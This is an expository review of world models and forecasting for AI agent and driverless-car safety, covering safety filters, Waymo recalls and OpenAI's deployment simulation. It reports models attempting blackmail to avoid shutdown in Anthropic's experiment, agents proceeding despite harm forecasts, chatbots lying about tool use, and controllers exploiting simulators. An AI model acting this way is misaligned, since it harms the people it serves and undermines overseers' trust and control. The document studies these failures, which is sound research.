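*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, the best-known web agent of this kind. WebDreamer uses a language model to predict where possible actions would lead, then chooses an action based on these predictions. The main alternative, tree search, tries actions on the website itself and goes back when they don't work out, which is often impractical on real sites. On three benchmarks, WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that don't plan. It was competitive with tree search and four to five times as efficient.

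Li and colleagues tested the same idea on an irreversible step. In WebShop, buying a product ends the attempt, so the agent first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per attempt, the success rates of all seven agents rose by 1 to 16 percentage points.

More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but was 25.6% with up to fifty. GPT-5 gained 2.3 percentage points with two checks and 0.5 with fifty. Li and colleagues think repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour, because each check adds to the text the agent works from. Repetition also gives the simulator more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly approves one bad purchase in ten, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved.

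Such results can occur even when the simulator is accurate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions. They tested nine models that work with images and text, using two grid games, a navigation task and a simulated robot arm. Average success rose slightly for two models, stayed the same for one and fell for the other six.

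In FrozenLake, one of the games, the agent must cross a grid without falling. With the simulator available, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 61% to 45%. GPT-5 used the simulator in only about a fifth of its attempts. When the researchers made all the agents simulate before acting, average results got worse on every task.

Qian and colleagues found that agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Other agents simulated repeatedly without making progress. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that an agent can have a perfect simulator and still not benefit from it.

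### Predicting harm on a computer

Researchers, rather than the agents themselves, were the first to use simulated tools to look for harm. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented ToolEmu, in which a language model simulated the responses of 36 tools whose misuse could do serious damage. This let an agent make a disastrous mistake without harming anyone. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the 144 test cases, according to an automatic evaluator. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen. A later section covers testing with simulated tools before release.

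ToolEmu warns developers, whereas SafePred is a safety filter that warns the agent while it works. HarmonyGuard, an earlier filter, checks each action against safety rules without predicting what the action will lead to. Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o on OS-Harm, a set of desktop computer tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks containing planted text meant to make the agent do something else.

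| Test | Filter | Tasks without a rule broken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent safer and more successful. Some of the gain in success probably comes from its advice about plans, since the filter also detects when an action doesn't help with the task. Most of the safety gain on WASP does not depend on prediction, because HarmonyGuard achieved nearly as much without it.

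Prediction should matter most when harm appears later, as when an agent stores a password where others can read it. Chen and colleagues selected 44 such tasks from OS-Harm. The agent broke a rule in three of them without a filter, in three with HarmonyGuard and in none with SafePred. This is the right kind of comparison, but a difference of three tasks is too small to support a firm conclusion. The paper also gives a completion rate of 35% for these tasks, but that is the figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Its other numbers imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a filter.

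On recorded WASP sessions, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If these errors were independent, a task of 20 safe steps would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm usually delays the task rather than ending it, because the agent can propose another action. SafePred also nearly doubled the tokens (the pieces of words a language model reads and writes) used per task and roughly tripled the time taken.

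Another benchmark suggests that ordinary filters miss dangers that depend on the state of the computer. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) keeps the instructions of existing tasks but changes the computer's state so that carrying them out in the obvious way could do harm. Out of 45 tasks, an agent without a filter completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. The strongest filter, which judged each action from the instruction and the current screen, reduced unsafe completions only to 15. Safe completions stayed at 28, so the filter apparently stopped two harmful attempts without leading the agent to a safe way of finishing those tasks.

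### A wider test of forecasts

SafePred's developers tested their own method. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on office-style digital tasks, using four newer models. In the first, the agent received no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a filter blocked actions with dangerous forecasts and made the agent propose others. The study scored safety and task completion from 0 to 100.

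| Agent | Safety without forecasts | Safety with optional forecasts | Safety with blocking | Completion without forecasts | Completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on these tasks, although GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work. Optional forecasts made two of the agents slightly less safe. The results were worse on simulated household tasks, where blocking raised the share of attempts that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three. Compared with using no forecasts, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household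 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the forecasts against recorded sessions. Several models identified risks in the next action fairly well but missed many more risks in later actions. This often did not show in their overall accuracy, because most actions are safe.

### Harm foreseen but not avoided

A correct forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. When forecasts were optional, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but Zhao and colleagues found that safety improved in at most 20% of the cases they assessed for each model.

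To test whether agents used the content of the forecasts, the researchers altered it. When they gave the blocked Qwen agent irrelevant explanations, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done can score well on safety even when the forecasts are wrong. A fair test of any such filter would compare it with one that blocks the same number of actions at random.

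The researchers then replaced the forecasts with actual results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts. Checking one action doesn't establish that later ones are safe. For example, a test could correctly show that moving the robot's logs to a spare disk is harmless, but the agent might erase that disk an hour later.

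The agents' written reasoning shows other failures. One agent took a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without checking further. Another tried the safer alternative the predictor had suggested, found it impossible, and went ahead with the risky action.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes models that recognised an action as harmful and deliberately chose it. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and several other models did so in most of theirs. Some wrote that blackmail was unethical or risky before sending the threat. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

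Foresight helped these models cause harm. An agent sees blackmail as useful only if it can predict how a frightened executive will react, so a more accurate world model would have made the threat more effective.

The scenarios were highly artificial. The researchers gave the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, and put the compromising information where the model could hardly miss it. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Some models also suspected that they were being tested. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A model's written reasoning may also not reveal what determined its choice. The experiments therefore show that a model can describe a harm and still cause it, but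 they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

More accurate forecasts would not stop an agent that predicts harm and acts anyway. A person or another system has to receive the forecast and be able to block the action. If the same model both proposes and checks actions, it may excuse harmful ones that serve its goals, which is one reason for the proposals, covered later, to build predictors that have no goals. Using a separate model does not remove the other difficulties, though. When Zhao and colleagues had Gemini or DeepSeek models check the Qwen agent's actions, blocking again made the agent safer but left more of its work undone.

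## Replaying real crashes and conversations before release

Once a company has released a driverless car or a chatbot, it can compare what its tests predicted with what happened. The experiments described so far rarely allowed this, because few of the agents were used outside the laboratory. Developers of cars and chatbots can also start their rehearsals from records of real crashes and conversations.

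### A different driver in a fatal crash

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and calls their driving system the Waymo Driver. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, estimated how this system would have performed in fatal crashes.

Waymo's researchers began with the fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, they left out crashes that the Waymo Driver would not face, such as those outside its operating area and conditions. They then reconstructed 72 crashes in simulation and replaced a human driver in each with the Waymo Driver.

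Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) distinguishes the *initiator*, the driver whose action started the crash (for example, by running a red light), from the *responder*, who had to react. Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, so the researchers could test both roles, for a total of 91 simulations.

- As the initiator, in 52 simulations, the Waymo Driver avoided every crash and never needed an urgent manoeuvre to do so.
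- As the responder, in the other 39, it avoided 82%, or 32 crashes. In the remaining seven, it either made the crash less severe or another vehicle hit it from behind.

In a replay like this, a car that keeps to the speed limit could reach the junction later than the original driver and miss the collision by luck. Scanlon and colleagues developed a method for aligning the simulated car with the original crash.

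The result for initiators is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes begin with someone who is drunk, speeding or not looking, and software can avoid these crashes just by driving normally. Responding to another driver's mistake is a better test of skill. In later work on the same set of crashes, Waymo compared its system with a model of a human responder who is sober and always watching for danger. No real driver meets that standard all the time. The Waymo Driver avoided 12 of 16 conflicts and the model human avoided 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

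Nobody can check these estimates directly, since a fatal crash can't be run again with a different driver. The method is also limited because every crash in the set came from a human driver's mistake. The set can show whether software avoids those mistakes, but it contains none of the new ones that software might make.

### Altering recorded drives

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) that a car would record. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as images.

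A simulation can follow a recorded drive and then switch to generated sensor readings. If the Waymo Driver brakes where the recorded car kept going, the new model generates plausible sensor readings for the new position. Older methods rebuild the scene from recorded images, so they break down when the car strays too far from its original route and no images exist for that view.

Engineers can change a drive in three ways:

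- They can give the car different driving commands. Waymo's example is to ask whether the car could safely have driven on in a situation where it gave way.
- They can change the road layout, the traffic lights, or the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a change in words, such as snow, fog or nightfall, or ask for an entirely new scene.

Waymo's examples of new scenes include a tornado, an elephant on the road, a lorry blocking the road facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation for Waymo's sensors. Waymo considers these conversions its most realistic simulations because they start from real footage. Long scenes are harder to simulate because the picture becomes less stable over time. Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for them.

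Wayve, a British company, announced a similar model called GAIA-3 in December 2025. GAIA-3 regenerates a recorded drive with the car on a different path, such as drifting toward oncoming traffic, while keeping the rest of the scene consistent with the recording. Engineers can use it to turn an uneventful drive into a near collision that would be too dangerous to stage on a road. But real drivers brake or swerve when a car drifts toward them, so the simulated outcome can be worse than the real one if the other cars keep to their recorded paths.

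Waymo claims that its car masters complex situations in billions of simulated miles "long before it encounters them on public roads". The announcement shows that the model can generate convincing scenes, but it gives no figures on whether the car behaves in them as it would on the road. The Veo study made this kind of comparison for robot arms. Such a comparison may be impossible for the strangest scenes, because Waymo is unlikely to have a real lidar recording of an elephant in traffic to compare with the generated one.

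Simulating a hazard also doesn't establish that the car will handle it. Some weeks after the announcement, Waymo had to restrict where and when its cars drove because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). All the affected cars had an interim update by 20 April 2026. The flooded street in the announcement was a quiet cul-de-sac. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a fast road, or it may have done so and missed the problem.

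### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign when children are getting on or off, and other drivers have to wait. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

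Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it submitted in December. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Software released on 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

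The old feature had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous when the predictor changed, a separate part of the software that performs some of the functions of a world model. The old feature could therefore have passed tests that used the old predictions.

Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its cars on the road. In October its engineers examined a rise in such cases and identified the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

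### What is known about why testing missed it

The recall form describes the fault but doesn't explain why tests before the August release missed it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for every test, simulation and analysis related to the behaviour, including the measures used and the findings. Until that evidence is public, any explanation is partly guesswork.

Rarity alone does not convincingly explain why simulated testing missed the problem. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. If all 25 happened in the roughly nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix, the rate was about one per 700,000 miles. Ten million simulated miles that faithfully copied ordinary traffic would then have contained about 14 violations. Either the simulations of the new software included too few buses of this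 kind, or they did not reproduce the conditions that made the car move off, or they produced the behaviour but the tests did not count it as a failure.

The last possibility matters because none of the real incidents led to a collision, so a test that counts only collisions would have passed all of them. The rehearsal would have represented the hazard and reached it, but the test would not have classified it as harmful.

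The fix did not end the violations. On 24 November, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would agree to the Austin school district's request to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. It believed that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had stated on the recall form that it had validated the fix, but did not describe how. In December it tested its software with real school buses in Austin. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by the middle of January.

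One of the later incidents shows how simulating only the software could miss the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then prompted a human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. To predict this, a rehearsal would have to include the assistant and the chance of a wrong answer.

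Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. So Waymo's cars could do better than human drivers, as the company claims, and still break the law often enough to endanger children.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

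Waymo found another failure on the road in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some may not have recognised the construction zone, and others may have recognised it but prioritised avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, the first remedy did not cover every way the failure could occur.

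### Continuing a real conversation with a new model

Crash reconstructions predict what would have happened in the past. OpenAI has used a similar method to predict how often a new chatbot will misbehave, and then checked the forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

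Suppose someone planning a kitchen asks OpenAI's current chatbot a few questions about tiles, then asks what 37 tiles would cost at £4.85 each. The chatbot answers and the conversation goes on. OpenAI can later replay this conversation with its next model before releasing it.

1. **Keep the opening.** The researchers pick a user message at random from recent conversations. They keep everything up to and including that message, here the question about the price, and remove the old model's answer and all that followed.
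2. **Generate the next reply.** The new model answers instead. Suppose it opens a web browser, uses it as a calculator, and behaves as though it had looked something up. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking*.
3. **Look for new problems.** An automated audit searches all the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before.
4. **Grade the replies.** For each known kind of misbehaviour, a language model with fixed instructions decides whether the reply is an example. If 17 replies in a million are calculator hacking, the forecast is 1.7 per 100,000.
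5. **Compare with later use.** After the release, the same graders judge the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to either.

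They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mainly dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as lying about what a tool did, but they also include signs that the model thinks it is being tested.

Real conversations have an advantage over written tests because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classed nearly all records from six groups of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

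### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's usual tests, which include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. One might expect a new model that does worse on these prompts to do worse in use. The second assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

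The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases give 27 forecasts of whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27, including small changes that are harder to predict, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

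Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts concerned support for extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test showed no change. In real use, the rate of unsafe replies went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. A random sample of ordinary conversations revealed changes that prompts chosen for their difficulty did not. But the evidence is limited, because there were only 13 cases and they repeat the same few categories.

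Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives three of the better and three of the worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
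| Presenting facts the model's own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The forecast was furthest off in the last row, where it predicted 170 cases of calculator hacking per ten million replies and the actual rate was about 3,500. Assuming no change would have been much closer.

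Over all 20 categories, deployment simulation did no better than assuming no change. To compare the methods, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the later count. If the forecast probability is p and the behaviour occurs K times in N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 categories of 20, but its average was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66).

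This score gives common behaviours the most influence, and three of them account for most of the result. The simulation gained almost exactly as much by predicting the rise in lying about tools as it lost on false facts, so its loss on calculator hacking left it behind overall. By a simpler measure, the ratio between the forecast and the real rate, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is useful when a model's behaviour changes and adds error otherwise, but a developer does not know before the release which behaviours will change.

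Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. Any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones, including one that assumes rates don't change, is likely to show a high correlation.

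The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, so they rest on forecasts made when the model was already in use. The first set did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

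Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes in the comparison, one in the estimates from difficult prompts and one in a copied rate. Both had favoured deployment simulation. After the corrections, deployment simulation still beat the estimates from difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They do not count this result as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

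The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking, which was fairly common, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers checked afterwards and found that their audit would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. That would rule out any new misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, if the audit always detects something that appears ten times.

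### Why imperfect copies of the environment mattered most

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by taking openings from its real conversations and having it answer them again in the simulation. Since the model and the openings were the same as in real use, any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the simulated environment or from chance.

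To measure the effect of the openings, the researchers kept the model and the simulation fixed and compared openings from GPT-5.2's conversations with openings from GPT-5.4's. These differences were smaller. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with 21-fold for calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different system from the one that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is plausible for calculator hacking in particular, because it depends on a browser. If the simulated browser is slower, fails more often or returns different pages, the model may use it less, and nobody will see what it does with the real one. The delivery robot's developers would have the same problem if they copied every parcel and corridor exactly but gave the simulated floor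 the wrong grip.

Changes in how people use the models still matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

### Simulating tools without touching real ones

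A model needs little beyond the conversation to reply about tiles, but an agent that writes software may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The developers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the damage they want to predict. They also can't rebuild every system as it was at the time.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools, as ToolEmu did. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, its programming agent. The simulating model, GPT-5.4, had four kinds of help:

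- It could read the original session. If the new model gives the same command as the old one did, the simulator can return the same result, including any network failures.
- It had a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need nothing from outside can really run there.
- It could search a database of past commands and their results.
- It could look things up on network services but could not change anything.

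To measure realism, the researchers showed a second program, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help. When the simulation had all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator came from the same model and may miss the same mistakes. A continuation can also look realistic but be wrong about something important, such as whether the robot's logs have a backup. The original session is less useful when the new model acts very differently, just as a recorded drive is less useful once the car leaves the recorded route. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often with simulated tools as it had in real tasks. The researchers published forecasts for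 GPT-5.5 but did not compare them with its later behaviour.

### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI made the models, the simulation and the graders, and only OpenAI has its users' conversations. To find out whether independent examiners could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to have them published. They had each new model respond to 100,000 of them.

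The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some graders use that reasoning to recognise dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

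### Harms too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a chatbot with many millions of users would soon produce it. They suggest using importance sampling, described earlier, to estimate how common such failures are.

Importance sampling can't help if the old conversations lack openings that would prompt the behavior being tested. People ask a chatbot for what they believe it can do. If a new model can move money between a user's bank accounts and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain few requests for transfers, and sampling more of those conversations will not show how the new model handles such requests.

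## How rehearsal misses or hides a danger

OpenAI's simulation was wrong about calculator hacking by a factor of 21, although nothing in its method favoured that particular mistake. An agent that uses a world model to choose its actions has a worse problem, because picking the action with the best predicted outcome favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too good. This is called model exploitation, and it happens even when the model's predictions are right on average.

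### Why searching harder makes it worse

Suppose the delivery robot compares 100 ways of getting past the staircase, and each has a true 10% risk of a fall. The model's predictions are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 100 predictions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the truth. The plan that looks safest therefore appears to have a risk of

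10 − 2.5 × 2 = 5%.

The robot picks this plan and expects half as many falls as it will have. Comparing more plans makes the prediction worse:

| Plans compared | Apparent risk of the safest-looking plan | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 10% |

Because all the plans so far are equally dangerous, the robot's inaccurate forecast has not increased its risk. Suppose the robot can also take a slow route, which it has driven so often that the model predicts its 6% risk exactly. There is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 other plans has a predicted risk below 6%, so the robot usually takes a 10% risk instead of a 6% one. The search tends to pick plans that go through the parts of the building where the model has the least data, because its predictions there can be far too optimistic.

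A second model with independent errors would help, because it would bring the estimate of the chosen plan's risk back to 10% on average. But two models trained on the same log probably share many errors. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model's confidence can be accurate on average and still be too high for the plans a planner selects.

### The agent that put out fireballs

Training a policy in rollouts has the same weakness, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well in the model. In their first experiments with Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber found that the controller had learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. No movement has this effect in the actual game. The section "Playing the Model, Not the Game" in *AI Finds A Way* (2026)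 also describes this case.

Unlike a human player, the controller received the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to all the memory of a game engine, and think it helped the controller find movements that manipulated the model.

Their remedy was to raise the temperature τ. A common way to apply a temperature is to raise the probability of each possible event to the power 1/τ and then rescale the results to add up to 1. A monster's 5% chance of shooting would then become about 7% at τ = 1.15 and less than one in a trillion at τ = 0.1. In the experiment at τ = 0.1, the monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so it had no fireballs to practise on. This explains why it did well in the model but badly in the game.

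Higher temperatures restored the fireballs and made it harder for the controller to rely on tricks. But the simulated player also sometimes died through bad luck, and with too much randomness the controller learned little. Average scores in the game were highest after training at τ = 1.15, but scores varied much less after training at τ = 1.30, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556. One standard deviation below the average is 536 steps for τ = 1.15 and 614 for τ = 1.30, so a designer who cares most about bad episodes might reasonably prefer the controller trained at τ = 1.30, despite its lower average.

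### Keeping rollouts short

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which Thomas and colleagues later used as a comparison for their safety penalty. An MBPO agent starts each simulated rollout from a real situation in its replay buffer and stops after a few steps, before errors accumulate much.

The best length depends on a trade-off. The replay buffer mostly shows where the old policy led, so a rollout is useful because it shows where the new policy leads. But each simulated step also adds some model error. Let ε_π be the largest total variation between the old and new policies' choices, and let ε_m be the model's error under the new policy. The limit that Janner and colleagues prove on the gap between simulated and real returns implies that extending a rollout from k steps to k + 1 helps only if

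γ^k ε_π > ε_m.

With γ = 0.99, a policy change of 0.1 and a model error of 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps. If the model error is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, so the agent should not use the model.

Nobody knows the model's error under a policy that has not yet acted. Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst case, adding 2ε_π to the error measured on old data. The sum is always larger than ε_π, so under this assumption, using a model is never justified. They then measured how quickly the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more data, which justified short rollouts.

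In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard method without a model after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, although one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

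Janner and colleagues also tested for exploitation by running the trained hopper policy both in the model and in the real task, and the returns matched closely. In the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. This is good evidence that short rollouts can prevent exploitation, at least when the agent keeps collecting real data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MBPO's training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but calls the real ones essential for limiting the model's bias.

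Short rollouts can miss dangers that are farther away. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second covers only 75 centimetres in a five-step rollout. If it has never been within a metre of the stairs, no five-step rollout from a place it has visited will reach them. The robot's long-range value estimates won't account for a fall either, because they can include one only after it has occurred in a rollout or on a real trip.

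*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) improves on a fixed rollout length by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the length accordingly. The robot would probably get long rollouts on familiar carpet and very short ones near the stairs. That makes sense for learning to deliver parcels, but it cuts rehearsal short where an unfamiliar danger is most likely.

### Penalties for uncertainty

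Some agents learn only from a fixed log and can't correct their models by trying things out. Researchers developed MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, for such agents. As Wang and colleagues describe them, both make the model pessimistic where it is uncertain. MOPO penalises uncertain rollouts, in effect replacing each predicted reward with

predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL builds a pessimistic version of the model around uncertain steps, so that a policy gains nothing by relying on them.

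A MOPO-style penalty adds λ times the standard deviation to the predicted risk of each of the robot's plans. With λ = 1, the predicted risk of the safest-looking of the 100 uncertain plans rises from 5% to 7%, so the robot stays on its familiar 6% route. But if the robot compares 10,000 uncertain plans, the lowest predicted risk rises from 2.3% to only 4.3%, and it leaves the familiar route again. Preventing this would require a λ of about 1.9. The penalty may therefore need to increase with the number of plans the robot compares.

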